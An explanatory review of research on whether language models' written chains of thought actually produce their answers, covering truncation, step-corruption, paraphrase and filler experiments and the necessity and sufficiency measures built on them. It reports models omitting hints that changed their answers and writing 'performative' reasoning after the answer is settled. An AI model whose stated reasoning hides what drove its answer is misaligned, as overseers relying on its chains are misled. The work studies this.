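# Testing whether a language model's written reasoning produces its answer, and whether that reasoning is deduction or shortcut

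## Two questions: does the conclusion follow, and did the reasoning produce it?

A chain of thought (or chain) is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it gives its answer. Most current models write one for any question that takes more than a step or two. Readers, including many researchers, tend to take the chain as an explanation of the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chains of thought by their claims about chains. They estimate that 217 of the papers, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, present a method or safety argument that relies on the chain being a true account of the model's computation.

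Whether a chain of reasoning deserves trust depends on whether its conclusion follows from the written steps and whether those steps produced the conclusion. These two questions are easy to confuse. Anyone who knows some logic can check the first by reading the chain. The second is about how the model reached its answer, which reading alone can't establish.

### How a model writes a chain and an answer

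A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token it knows, picks one, appends it and starts again. The chain and the answer therefore form one continuous sequence, a point that *CausalFlip* (2026) makes in its notation by writing the output as a single string with the reasoning at the front and the answer at the back. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into the same two parts. For one particular chain, the probability of the whole output is

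P(step 1 | question) × P(step 2 | question, step 1) × … × P(answer | question, all steps)

and summing over every chain the model might have written gives the overall probability of the answer. The last factor matters most here. The answer can depend on the steps, but it can also depend on the question, which is still in view when the model writes its final line. Nothing in the design of the model settles how much weight each gets.

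Early models wrote chains of reasoning when a user asked them to think step by step, whereas reasoning models are trained to write them. According to Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, developers usually train the model first on many examples of written reasoning, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to encourage long chains. Such models commonly put the chain between two special markers and the answer after the closing one, a format that *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) starts from. The markers make it easy for experimenters to cut, edit or replace the chain.

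### A small deduction

The following problem adapts a format from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*.

- Facts: Alice is smart. Alice is cautious.
- Rules: If Alice is smart, she is evil. If Alice is evil and cautious, she is sad.
- Query: Is Alice sad?

She is sad, because smart gives evil by the first rule, and evil together with cautious gives sad by the second. This is deduction, which means deriving a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. The longest path through the proof has two inference steps, so its proof depth is 2. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true, so this one is valid whether or not smart people are actually evil. Zhang and colleagues draw their adjectives from a fixed list and give them no meaning beyond the rules, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. In their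 problems, a statement is provable if it is one of the facts, or if some rule leads to it and every condition of that rule is itself provable. The answer "no" means only that no proof exists.

A shortcut is a cue that often gives the right answer without the inference. In the Alice example, one shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the queried word appears at the end of some rule. "Sad" does, so the shortcut gives the right answer. If we remove the fact that Alice is cautious, the shortcut still gives "yes", although the conclusion no longer follows. Such cues can arise even without careless test design. Zhang and colleagues found that in one of their randomly generated collections, the answer was "yes" for well over half of the problems with more than 40 rules. This happens because adding a rule preserves every existing proof and may create new ones, so statements tend to become provable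 as the number of rules grows.

Højer objects to the word "reasoning". On this view, a model maps a context to probabilities for the next token, training fits those probabilities to data, and nothing in the procedure enforces logical relations, so apparent inference is a regularity that happens to hold. This seems right about guarantees, but how closely a model's output follows logic is still an empirical question. Højer suggests two ways to measure it. One is to change a problem in ways that preserve its logic and measure how much the model's output changes. The other is to take a rule of inference and measure how reliably the model gives the conclusion high probability when the premises are present. A model that relies on the end-of-rule cue could pass both checks on Alice's problem, because it answers "yes" whenever the rule about sadness is there. This shortcut can be detected by removing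 the fact that Alice is cautious, which alters the logic, and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

### Valid or invalid, used or ignored

Logical support means that the conclusion follows from the stated premises and steps. Causal support means that the written chain affects which answer the model gives. Either can be present without the other, and Alice's problem can illustrate all four combinations.

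| | The model uses the chain | The model ignores the chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid chain:** "Alice is smart, so she is evil. She is evil and cautious, so she is sad." | The model takes "yes" from the last written line. Had that line ended in "not sad", the answer would have been "no". | The model answers "yes" because "sad" stands at the end of a rule. The proof is correct and idle. |
| **Invalid chain:** "Alice is cautious, so she is sad." | The model takes "yes" from a faulty line. It would make the same mistake if Alice were not smart. | The model carries out both inferences internally and answers "yes" whatever the faulty line contains. |

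A chain is valid if every step follows from the facts, the rules and the earlier steps. The invalid chain's conclusion does follow from the facts and rules, but the step is faulty because the rule requires Alice to be evil as well as cautious, and the chain never establishes that she is both.

The answer is correct in all four cells of the table, so we cannot tell them apart by test score. We can read the chain to see whether the conclusion follows (the rows), but we need an experiment to find out whether the reasoning produced the answer (the columns).

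The second question, whether the reasoning produced the conclusion, concerns what epistemologists call the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. The entry discusses a lawyer who has a sound argument that a client is innocent but believes the client is innocent only out of faith in a card reading. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies the idea to language models.

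### The causal diagram

A simple diagram can connect the question, the reasoning chain and the answer with three arrows. One runs from the question to the chain, another from the chain to the answer, and a third directly from the question to the answer. The third arrow represents everything the model computes internally without writing it down.

The diagram shows why agreement between the written steps and the answer proves little. The question influences both, so they would tend to match even if no arrow joined them. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, sorted models into four types by which arrows were active on a given task. In their "causal chain", the answer depends on the written steps alone. In a "common cause", the instruction (the wording and hints around the question) influences both the steps and the answer, but the steps don't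 influence the answer. In a "full connection", the instruction and the steps both influence the answer, and in "isolation" neither does.

Their results for GPT-3.5-turbo show that the diagram can vary greatly between tasks, even within one model. On sums of large numbers, the model got 78.2% right with its own chain, 76.8% when the researchers supplied a perfect chain, and 76.4% when they put mistakes into the digits. A hint at a wrong answer, placed in the instruction, cut accuracy to 22.8%. Grade-school word problems showed the opposite pattern. Random digits in the chain cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while with the wrong hint it was 74.6%. The model followed its written working on the word problems but apparently disregarded it on the sums, even when the working was flawless. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023, so these figures are out of date for current models, but they suggest that any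 claim about the chain's role in a model should name the task.

Changing the digits in the chain is an intervention, as Pearl (2013) uses the term in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. The experimenter sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and sees what changes downstream. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's direct effect is its effect when each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would without treatment. Its indirect effect is the effect of leaving patients untreated but giving them the aspirin they would have taken under treatment.

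The same definitions apply to a chain. Take Alice's problem in two versions, a full one and a reduced one without the fact that she is cautious. Write p(question, chain) for the probability that the model answers "yes" when it sees that question followed by that chain. Then

direct effect = p(full, reduced chain) − p(reduced, reduced chain)

effect through the chain = p(reduced, full chain) − p(reduced, reduced chain)

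where "full chain" is the chain the model writes for the full problem, and likewise for the reduced one. Pearl notes that such quantities are rarely measurable in people, because the same patient would have to go through the trial both treated and untreated. Language models are easier subjects. An experimenter can restart the model and paste any chain after any question.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect of the drug is zero for this patient, and if aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, but the treatment works. A model that checks its chain against the question and answers "yes" only when the two agree would show the same pattern.

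### Causal support is less than faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately the written chain reflects the process that produced the answer. It requires more than a causal effect on the answer, because a chain can affect the answer and still omit other factors that affected it.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) measured such a case. They prefixed multiple-choice questions with a sentence attributing a particular answer to a Stanford professor, and looked at runs in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the professor in its chain. They computed the two effects defined above, with the hint as the change to the question. In three small models, on three sets of questions, the effect through the chain was reliably above zero: pasting the hinted chain after the unhinted question made the hinted answer more likely. Some of these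 chains may have mentioned the hint, because the automatic judge used to detect mentions caught only 31% of them in a check against human labels. In one larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, a hint planted in metadata gave a negative effect, meaning that the chain made the hinted answer less likely.

Researchers disagree about what to call a chain that omits a hint that changed the answer. Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful, because they require a faithful chain to disclose every critical cause of the answer. Zaman and Srivastava call it incomplete and reserve "unfaithful" for chains that misrepresent the computation. They argue that any short account of a process spread across a whole network must leave things out. Both sides accept that a chain need not report everything, but a hint that changed the answer by itself seems critical by any ordinary standard. Whichever term is used,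 the omission is serious for a reader who wants to know why the model chose its answer.

Barez and colleagues also list logical soundness among their conditions, though they grant that a model may itself reason incorrectly. It seems better to keep soundness separate, because an invalid chain that the model really followed is still an accurate record of its reasoning, and useful to anyone looking for the mistake.

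### Necessity and sufficiency

An average effect does not tell how often the chain was needed. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two quantities that do. Applied to a chain and a correct answer, they are:

- Probability of necessity (PN): among cases where the model wrote a chain and answered correctly, the share in which it would have been wrong without the chain.
- Probability of sufficiency (PS): among cases where the model wrote no chain and answered wrongly, the share in which a chain would have made it right.

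Both concern what would have happened otherwise, and accuracy figures alone do not fix them. They do so under two assumptions. One is that nothing which affects the answer also decides whether the model writes a chain, which holds if the experimenter decides. The other, called monotonicity, is that a chain never turns a right answer into a wrong one. With p₁ for accuracy with the chain and p₀ for accuracy without it,

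PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁  and  PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Suppose a model answers 100 problems like Alice's. It gets 90 right with a chain and 60 right when the experimenter makes it answer immediately without one (a forced answer). The formulas give PN = 0.30/0.90, or one third, and PS = 0.30/0.40, or three quarters. They assume monotonicity, which is doubtful because a model sometimes switches from a correct answer to a wrong one during a long chain. Without that assumption, the same two totals are consistent with a range of situations, and the table shows the ends of that range.

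| Problems the model gets… | Chain never hurts | Chain hurts as often as the totals allow |
|---|---|---|
| right with or without the chain | 60 | 50 |
| right only with the chain | 30 | 40 |
| right only without the chain | 0 | 10 |
| wrong both ways | 10 | 0 |
| **PN** | 30/90 = 0.33 | 40/90 = 0.44 |
| **PS** | 30/40 = 0.75 | 40/40 = 1.00 |

These match the general bounds that Tian and Pearl derive. An experimenter who records the result for each problem can fill in the counts directly, apart from randomness in how models pick tokens. The 60 also needs care, because models may write out reasoning even when the prompt asks only for an answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found that changing only this no-chain baseline can reverse which of two models appears to gain more from a chain.

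Yu and colleagues test whether each step in a chain is necessary. They replace the step, let a model write a new continuation, and have another model judge the result. A step counts as necessary if changing it changes the answer, and many steps fail this test. On grade-school mathematics, pruning the unnecessary steps cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Their estimate of sufficiency is looser than the definition, because they count a chain as sufficient if the model reaches the correct answer with it, even if the model would have solved the problem without it.

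### The backup-route problem

Suppose a model takes its answer from the last line of the chain whenever there is one, and otherwise computes the answer internally. On Alice's problem it writes the valid chain and answers "yes". An experimenter deletes the chain, and the model still answers "yes". The chain produced the answer in the original run, and the model computed it internally only after the deletion. The probability of necessity for this problem is still zero, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the chain was idle.

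These systems are well capable of such a backup. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of BERT, an older language model, by hand so that each layer after the first performs one step of inference. The 12-layer version solved every problem up to depth 10 without writing out any steps. This proves that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training finds them, though Alice's problem needs only two steps. Barez and colleagues give a simpler case. If the line "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from a chain about the square root of 144, the model still answers 12, which it may well have memorised. They connect this with the "Hydra effect", in which one part of a network compensates when researchers disable another. There is also some evidence that the written and unwritten routes share internal mechanisms. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found that removing certain internal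 features lowered the probability of the answer by similar amounts whether or not the model wrote a chain.

Philosophers call this structure overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. The table still stands if someone removes only the middle leg or only the four corner legs, but it would be odd to conclude that no leg holds it up.

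Replacing the chain is more informative than deleting it. If the experimenter substitutes a chain that ends in "so Alice is not sad", a model that reads its answer off the last line will switch to "no", and a model that ignores its chain will stay with "yes". A switch shows only that the chain can steer the answer. In the original run the chain and the direct path agreed, so the model may have been relying on either or both. Kevin McCain, whose account of basing the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, handles redundant causes by asking what a reason would do if the others were disabled. For a language model, that would mean disabling the direct path while leaving the chain in place, which requires access to the model's internal activations.

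Deletion is therefore more informative when the answer changes than when it stays the same. A changed answer means the chain probably mattered, unless the gap simply confused the model. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the chain, or it may have used it but been able to reach the answer another way. The easier the problem, the more likely it is that another way exists. On problems too hard for the model to answer directly, an unchanged answer would be much stronger evidence that the chain was unused.

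## Cutting the reasoning short to find when the answer is settled

In truncation, also called early answering, researchers cut the chain of reasoning after each sentence in turn and have the model answer from what remains. The series of answers shows roughly where the answer stops changing, whereas deleting the whole chain only allows one comparison, between an answer with reasoning and an answer without it. Truncation requires no access to the model's internals, and the experimenter doesn't have to write any replacement reasoning.

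### How truncation works

1. Let the model write its full chain and answer, and split the chain into sentences 1 to n.
2. Keep the question and the first i sentences, and delete the rest.
3. Add the marker that closes the reasoning, then the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
4. Record the answer that the model gives and its probability.
5. Repeat for every i from 0 (no chain) to n (the full chain).

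With invented figures, the result for Alice's problem might look like this.

| Sentences kept | Probability of "yes" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | |
| "Alice is smart, so she is evil." | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| The same, then "She is evil and cautious, so she is sad." | 0.98 | +0.33 |

The third step is there because some models keep reasoning after the cut. *OS-Pruner* (2026) closed the reasoning early and then let the models write freely. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, kept reasoning in the space meant for its answer, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave only an answer.

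A forced answer may just be the latest number in the text. *Drop the Act* (2026) gives two examples from grade-school mathematics. In one, the model answers 1,200 if stopped right after calculating an intermediate result, a range of 1,200 feet. In the other, it answers 80, a figure from the question, until it sets up and solves an equation that gives 163.

### From early answering to answer trajectories

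Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they also tried inserting mistakes into the chain, paraphrasing it and replacing it with filler. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant, on eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question they sampled 100 chains, which averaged four sentences, and cut each chain short after each sentence in turn. They then counted how often the model gave the same answer with the shortened chain as with the complete one.

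The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA). On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the forced answers seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences of the chain.

How often the chain changed answers had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the chain raised accuracy by only one point. Yet by Lanham and colleagues' summary measure, answers depended on the chain more on LogiQA than on any other task except AQuA. Many of the changed answers must have gone from right to wrong, or from one wrong option to another. The simple formulas for necessity and sufficiency rely on the assumption that a chain never hurts, which looks badly wrong for this task.

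Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, testing only what happened when all the reasoning was removed. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, it changed answers less often for larger models and easier sums. These results are consistent with a model relying on its written reasoning mainly when it cannot answer without it.

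Reasoning models write chains far longer than four sentences. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* applied the same procedure to four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and to gpt-oss-20b at two settings of reasoning effort. The table gives the range over these six configurations.

| Task | Questions where the forced answer never changed | Reasoning tokens written after the last change |
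|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Numeric answers (mathematics) | 8–31% | 25–51% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |

In the study's headline result, the smallest Qwen3 model's forced answer changed on only 32% of questions. That figure is an average over all four tasks, including tool choice, where there was almost nothing to work out. On the mathematics problems, the same model's forced answer changed at least once on 81% of questions. On three harder benchmarks, 32% to 67% of the reasoning still came after the answer last changed.

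Other work finds little sign of early settling. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, stopped Qwen 2.5-3B, an older model not trained for long reasoning, after each step of its own chains on grade-school word problems. It was right 2% of the time after the first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% with the full chain. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) used truncation to check whether its models were fixing answers early. In nearly all of them, the probability of the final answer rose on average as more of the chain was restored. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average can rise even if the probability stays flat in a good share of the chains.

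The result also depends on how "settled" is defined. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as settled only from the point after which every forced answer is correct. By that standard, most chains that settled did so near the end, and a forced answer that was correct at the start could become wrong later.

### The commitment boundary

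A chain can also shift the model's probabilities without changing its answer. On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that the forced answer matched the model's usual answer 67% of the time. For about two thirds of questions, reasoning concentrated probability on the candidate that was already leading, an effect that can't be seen from the answers alone.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore track confidence as well as the answer. Let Xᵢ be the question, the first i sentences and the answer-forcing text. The confidence at sentence i is the probability of the model's most likely next token:

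pᵢ = max P(next token | Xᵢ)

The change at each sentence is Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, and the commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest change. In the invented Alice example, the boundary would be the second sentence. An appendix describes pᵢ slightly differently, as the probability of the first token of the final answer. The two versions agree once the answer is settled, but before that only the first version can be high when another answer is more probable.

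They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Confidence tended to jump instead of climbing gradually. In 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b, the largest change in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model family. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%.

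Before the boundary, the model made one or more confident guesses in many chains and later dropped them. Chains with such guesses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306, for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500). After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its no-chain and full-chain levels in every chain Scalena and colleagues analysed. They call this later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

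A further test changed a random share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains on AIME problems by 1 to 5. One condition kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in it. The other kept the full chain and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Numbers altered | Answer preserved, altered before the boundary | Answer preserved, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
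| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the two conditions differ in more than where the errors were. When the errors came early, the model had no later text that might restate the right numbers, and when they came late, it still had an intact derivation to read. The bottom right figure is also hard to reconcile with the word "epiphenomenal", because altering half of the numbers in the later text would not have changed 28% of the answers if that text had no influence.

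These results apply to a selected set of chains. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain where the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every chain that raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They would have dropped the Alice example for both reasons. The rule makes sense for locating a rise in confidence, since there has to be one, but it means the study doesn't measure how often chains matter in general. They also discarded chains where a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 can. This removed about 9% of chains overall but 57% of Gemma's on AIME, so Gemma's figure for that benchmark comes from a small and unusual remainder.

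### Reasoning Theater

A forced answer shows what the model would say if stopped. It leaves open whether someone reading the chain could have known that answer by then. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its chain:

- a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations;
- a forced answer;
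- a text reader, which is another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that sees only the written chain and may reply that it contains no answer yet.

They call a chain performative when the first two methods find the final answer well before the reader does. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b on easier questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and harder ones from GPQA-Diamond.

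On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the chain, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On the science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose along the chain and took the difference between the probe's rate and the reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions; for gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227. A value near zero means that the two accuracies rise at the same rate, which would also happen if the probe stayed ahead by a constant amount. The reader's freedom to abstain probably widens the gap too, since the chain can point towards an answer for some time before stating one.

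Model size had a similar effect to difficulty. On the recall questions, the accuracy of a probe on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. A probe on the largest model was accurate almost immediately.

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether the model writes backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations even when its answer is already settled. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 chains on the recall questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These chains averaged 0.020 such turns per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For backtracking alone, the rates were 0.001 and 0.003. They conclude that these turns reflect real uncertainty and occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in confidence. The figures support only the weaker claim that the turns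 are about half as common in chains where the probe's confidence stays high throughout.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 would print. It first favoured an answer based on Python 2, then wrote that the two versions differ, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. This timing did not hold in general. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations on the recall questions tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction, while gpt-oss-120b's tended to come first, and the pattern depended on how many steps the researchers allowed between the two.

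Scalena and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the commitment boundary as before it. Both findings can be true, because a hard question may produce more hesitant language throughout the chain. The language would then be evidence of the question's difficulty, but only weak evidence of whether the answer is still open at that point.

### Difficulty or model family

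Boppana and colleagues say that how early an answer settles depends on the difficulty of the task, but Scalena and colleagues say that model family has a stronger effect.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain where the model was right without reasoning, which removed the easy cases that produce the largest effect in *Reasoning Theater*. All four of their benchmarks are also fairly hard. With little variation in difficulty, differences between models would stand out more. They also use a different measure, how far through the chain the answer settles, which depends on both how soon the model reaches the answer and how much it writes afterwards.

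Each study also contains some support for the other. On the same science questions, Boppana and colleagues' measure differed greatly between models, at 0.012 for one and 0.227 for the other. Scalena and colleagues grant that models may spend more of the chain choosing between options on more complex tasks.

The figures from *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* suggest a way to reconcile them. Whether the forced answer changed at all depended mostly on the task. Every model had far more unchanged answers on multiple choice than on mathematics. On mathematics, the share of the reasoning written after the last change depended more on the model and its settings, ranging from 25% for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort to 51% for two of the Qwen3 models. So difficulty may largely decide whether a chain is needed, and training may largely decide how long the model continues once it has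 an answer. This is tentative, since no single experiment has yet varied both difficulty and training over a wide range.

### The no-chain baseline

All of these measurements start from the answer at i = 0. It sets a chain's starting confidence and provides p₀ in the formulas for necessity and sufficiency, and Scalena and colleagues used it to select which chains to keep. The two common ways to obtain this answer can give very different results.

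An experimenter can request a direct answer by asking the model for its final answer without any working, or force one by starting the answer for it and letting it add only a few words. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* compared the two methods, limiting most forced answers to 16 tokens. When asked for the answer alone, 29 open-weight models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of grade-school and competition mathematics questions. A language model acting as judge found reasoning steps in about two thirds of these longer replies.

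One clear case is Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model tested with its reasoning mode switched off. On 398 competition mathematics questions, prompting it to reason step by step raised accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced answers. But 79% of the requested answers were long, so most of this supposed no-reasoning baseline probably contained reasoning already. The 2.7-point gain alone would wrongly suggest that the model hardly needs its written reasoning.

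The forced answer is the better baseline for the causal question because a requested answer can still involve the reasoning that the experimenter wants to remove. Forced accuracy was also more stable, staying between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings of the request, while requested accuracy rose and fell with how often the models reasoned.

Still, cutting a model's reasoning short and starting its answer for it can itself change how it answers, and a model trained always to reason first may do badly simply because the format is unfamiliar. Boppana and colleagues suspect something similar in their smaller models, where forced answers lagged behind the probe. If so, truncation would overstate how much the chain contributes.

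### What a forced answer leaves out

An answer that is settled at one point in a chain may still change later. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) separate two probabilities at each point: that the answer would be correct if the model stopped there, and that the final answer will be correct if it continues. Truncation measures only the first.

They showed that a forced answer can differ greatly from the answer the model eventually reaches, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. At 90 points where the forced answer was correct, they inserted a sentence saying that an error had been found and giving a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct only 32.2% of the time, and most of them repeated the planted answer. When the model continued reasoning instead, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared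 with 94.4% without the insertion. A truncation curve would have shown a sharp drop in accuracy at the insertion, even though final accuracy barely changed.

After the commitment boundary, a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer and its probability unchanged, so it counts as idle under truncation. The same check might have changed the answer if there had been a mistake, and the recovery from planted errors suggests that later reasoning can do this. However, according to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), most checks of a complete solution end by restating the first answer, whether or not it was right, while small checks made along the way do correct errors.

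When researchers plot the accuracy of forced answers against the number of tokens written, using only chains that are still running, accuracy often falls. This can happen even while answers improve, because the chains that remain are increasingly the difficult ones. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Zhou and colleagues split this into a gain of 8.5 points within chains that kept running and a loss of 16.8 points because the chains that finished early, and so left the average, were more often correct.

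Truncation is weakest as evidence about single steps, because it never shows the model a later sentence without the earlier ones. Each change in probability measures what a sentence adds to the text before it, so a step that only prepares for later ones gets almost no credit, and the sentence that states the result may get nearly all of it. In the Alice example, the first sentence raised the probability of "yes" by 0.05 and the second by 0.33. The larger increase doesn't show that the second sentence contributed more, since it uses the fact that Alice is evil, which the first sentence established. To find out whether the first sentence was needed, an experimenter has to alter or remove it while leaving the second in place.

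## Corrupting or deleting a step and watching the answer

In Alice's problem, an experimenter could test the first step by changing it to "Alice is smart, so she is kind." If the model now answers "no", its answer depended on that step. If it still answers "yes", it may have ignored the step, detected the mistake, or worked out the answer again from the question.

### Mistakes, paraphrases and filler

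Alongside truncation, Lanham and colleagues ran three tests of this kind, each for a different way in which a chain could mislead a reader.

The mistake test checks whether the model ignores what it has written. Another language model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population with at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

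Adding mistakes to the reasoning changed more answers than cutting it short did on all eight tasks. Lanham and colleagues' summary measure, which is 0 if the answer never changes, was 0.52 for mistakes and 0.44 for truncation on the algebra problems. On the easiest science questions it was 0.07 and 0.02. The mistakes may not explain the whole difference, because the model also rewrote the rest of its reasoning with some randomness, which can change the answer even without a mistake.

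The paraphrase test checks whether a model stores useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, where a reader would miss it. If it does, rewording the chain would lower accuracy. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and the original model then finished the chain. They did not paraphrase the end because it nearly always states the answer, which a paraphrase would preserve. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all tasks.

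The filler test checks whether a chain might help regardless of its content, because every extra token gives the model another round of processing. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain, and accuracy did not rise. Extra tokens alone therefore didn't help this model, which had presumably never learned to use dots. Garcia cites later work in which filler tokens did support hidden computation. The test also can't show whether a model does computation that it doesn't write down while it writes real words.

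### The answer line

Garcia found that corruption tests can detect where the answer is written rather than where the reasoning happens. Solutions in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia gave 300 of these ready-made solutions to Qwen 2.5-3B. Corrupting the last third of the steps lowered accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia first removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points.

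In another test, Garcia kept the reasoning correct and put a wrong answer in the last line. Models with 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer. Larger models followed the wrong line less often. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1%. A small model that copies the last line will therefore seem to depend heavily on its final steps. The models had not written these solutions, though, and might treat their own differently.

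### Continuation-based testing

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, developed a version of the mistake test that also records how the model reacts:

1. Keep the questions that the model answers correctly with a chain of at least three steps.
2. Change one step, about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain.
3. Delete everything after it.
4. Make the model continue from the changed step to a new answer.
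5. Classify the continuation as bypass, self-correction or error propagation.

In one of their examples, a girl has five apples. The original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The changed step is "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12."

| The model continues | Label |
|---|---|
| "So she has 8 apples total." | Bypass: it carries on correctly without mentioning the change |
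| "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7." | Self-correction: it points out the error and recovers |
| "She now has 12 apples." | Error propagation: it follows the error to a wrong answer |

They applied this mainly to Gemma-2-9B-IT, an older and fairly small Google model, using GSM8K, MMLU's exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mix of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Task | Accuracy before any change | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
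|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the chain of thought has little effect on the answer in easy tasks, but that the answer comes to depend on it as tasks get harder for the model. Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate on all three tasks, propagated more errors on each (12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%).

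Early changes did more damage than late ones. Error propagation fell from 33.5% for changes a quarter of the way through the reasoning to 22.5% for changes at three quarters, partly because an early error has more steps left to spread through. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also corrupts a step and cuts the rest, to find where corruption most influences the model's prediction.

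### Difficulty or type of edit

The three tasks differed in the type of corruption as well as in difficulty. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators. On the other two, they inserted sentences, such as a confident claim that the answer is B. The low rate on GSM8K could therefore mean that the problems are easy or that changed numbers are easy to ignore. To test these explanations, they added wrong statements to GSM8K chains and changed numbers in multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The table shows how often errors propagated.

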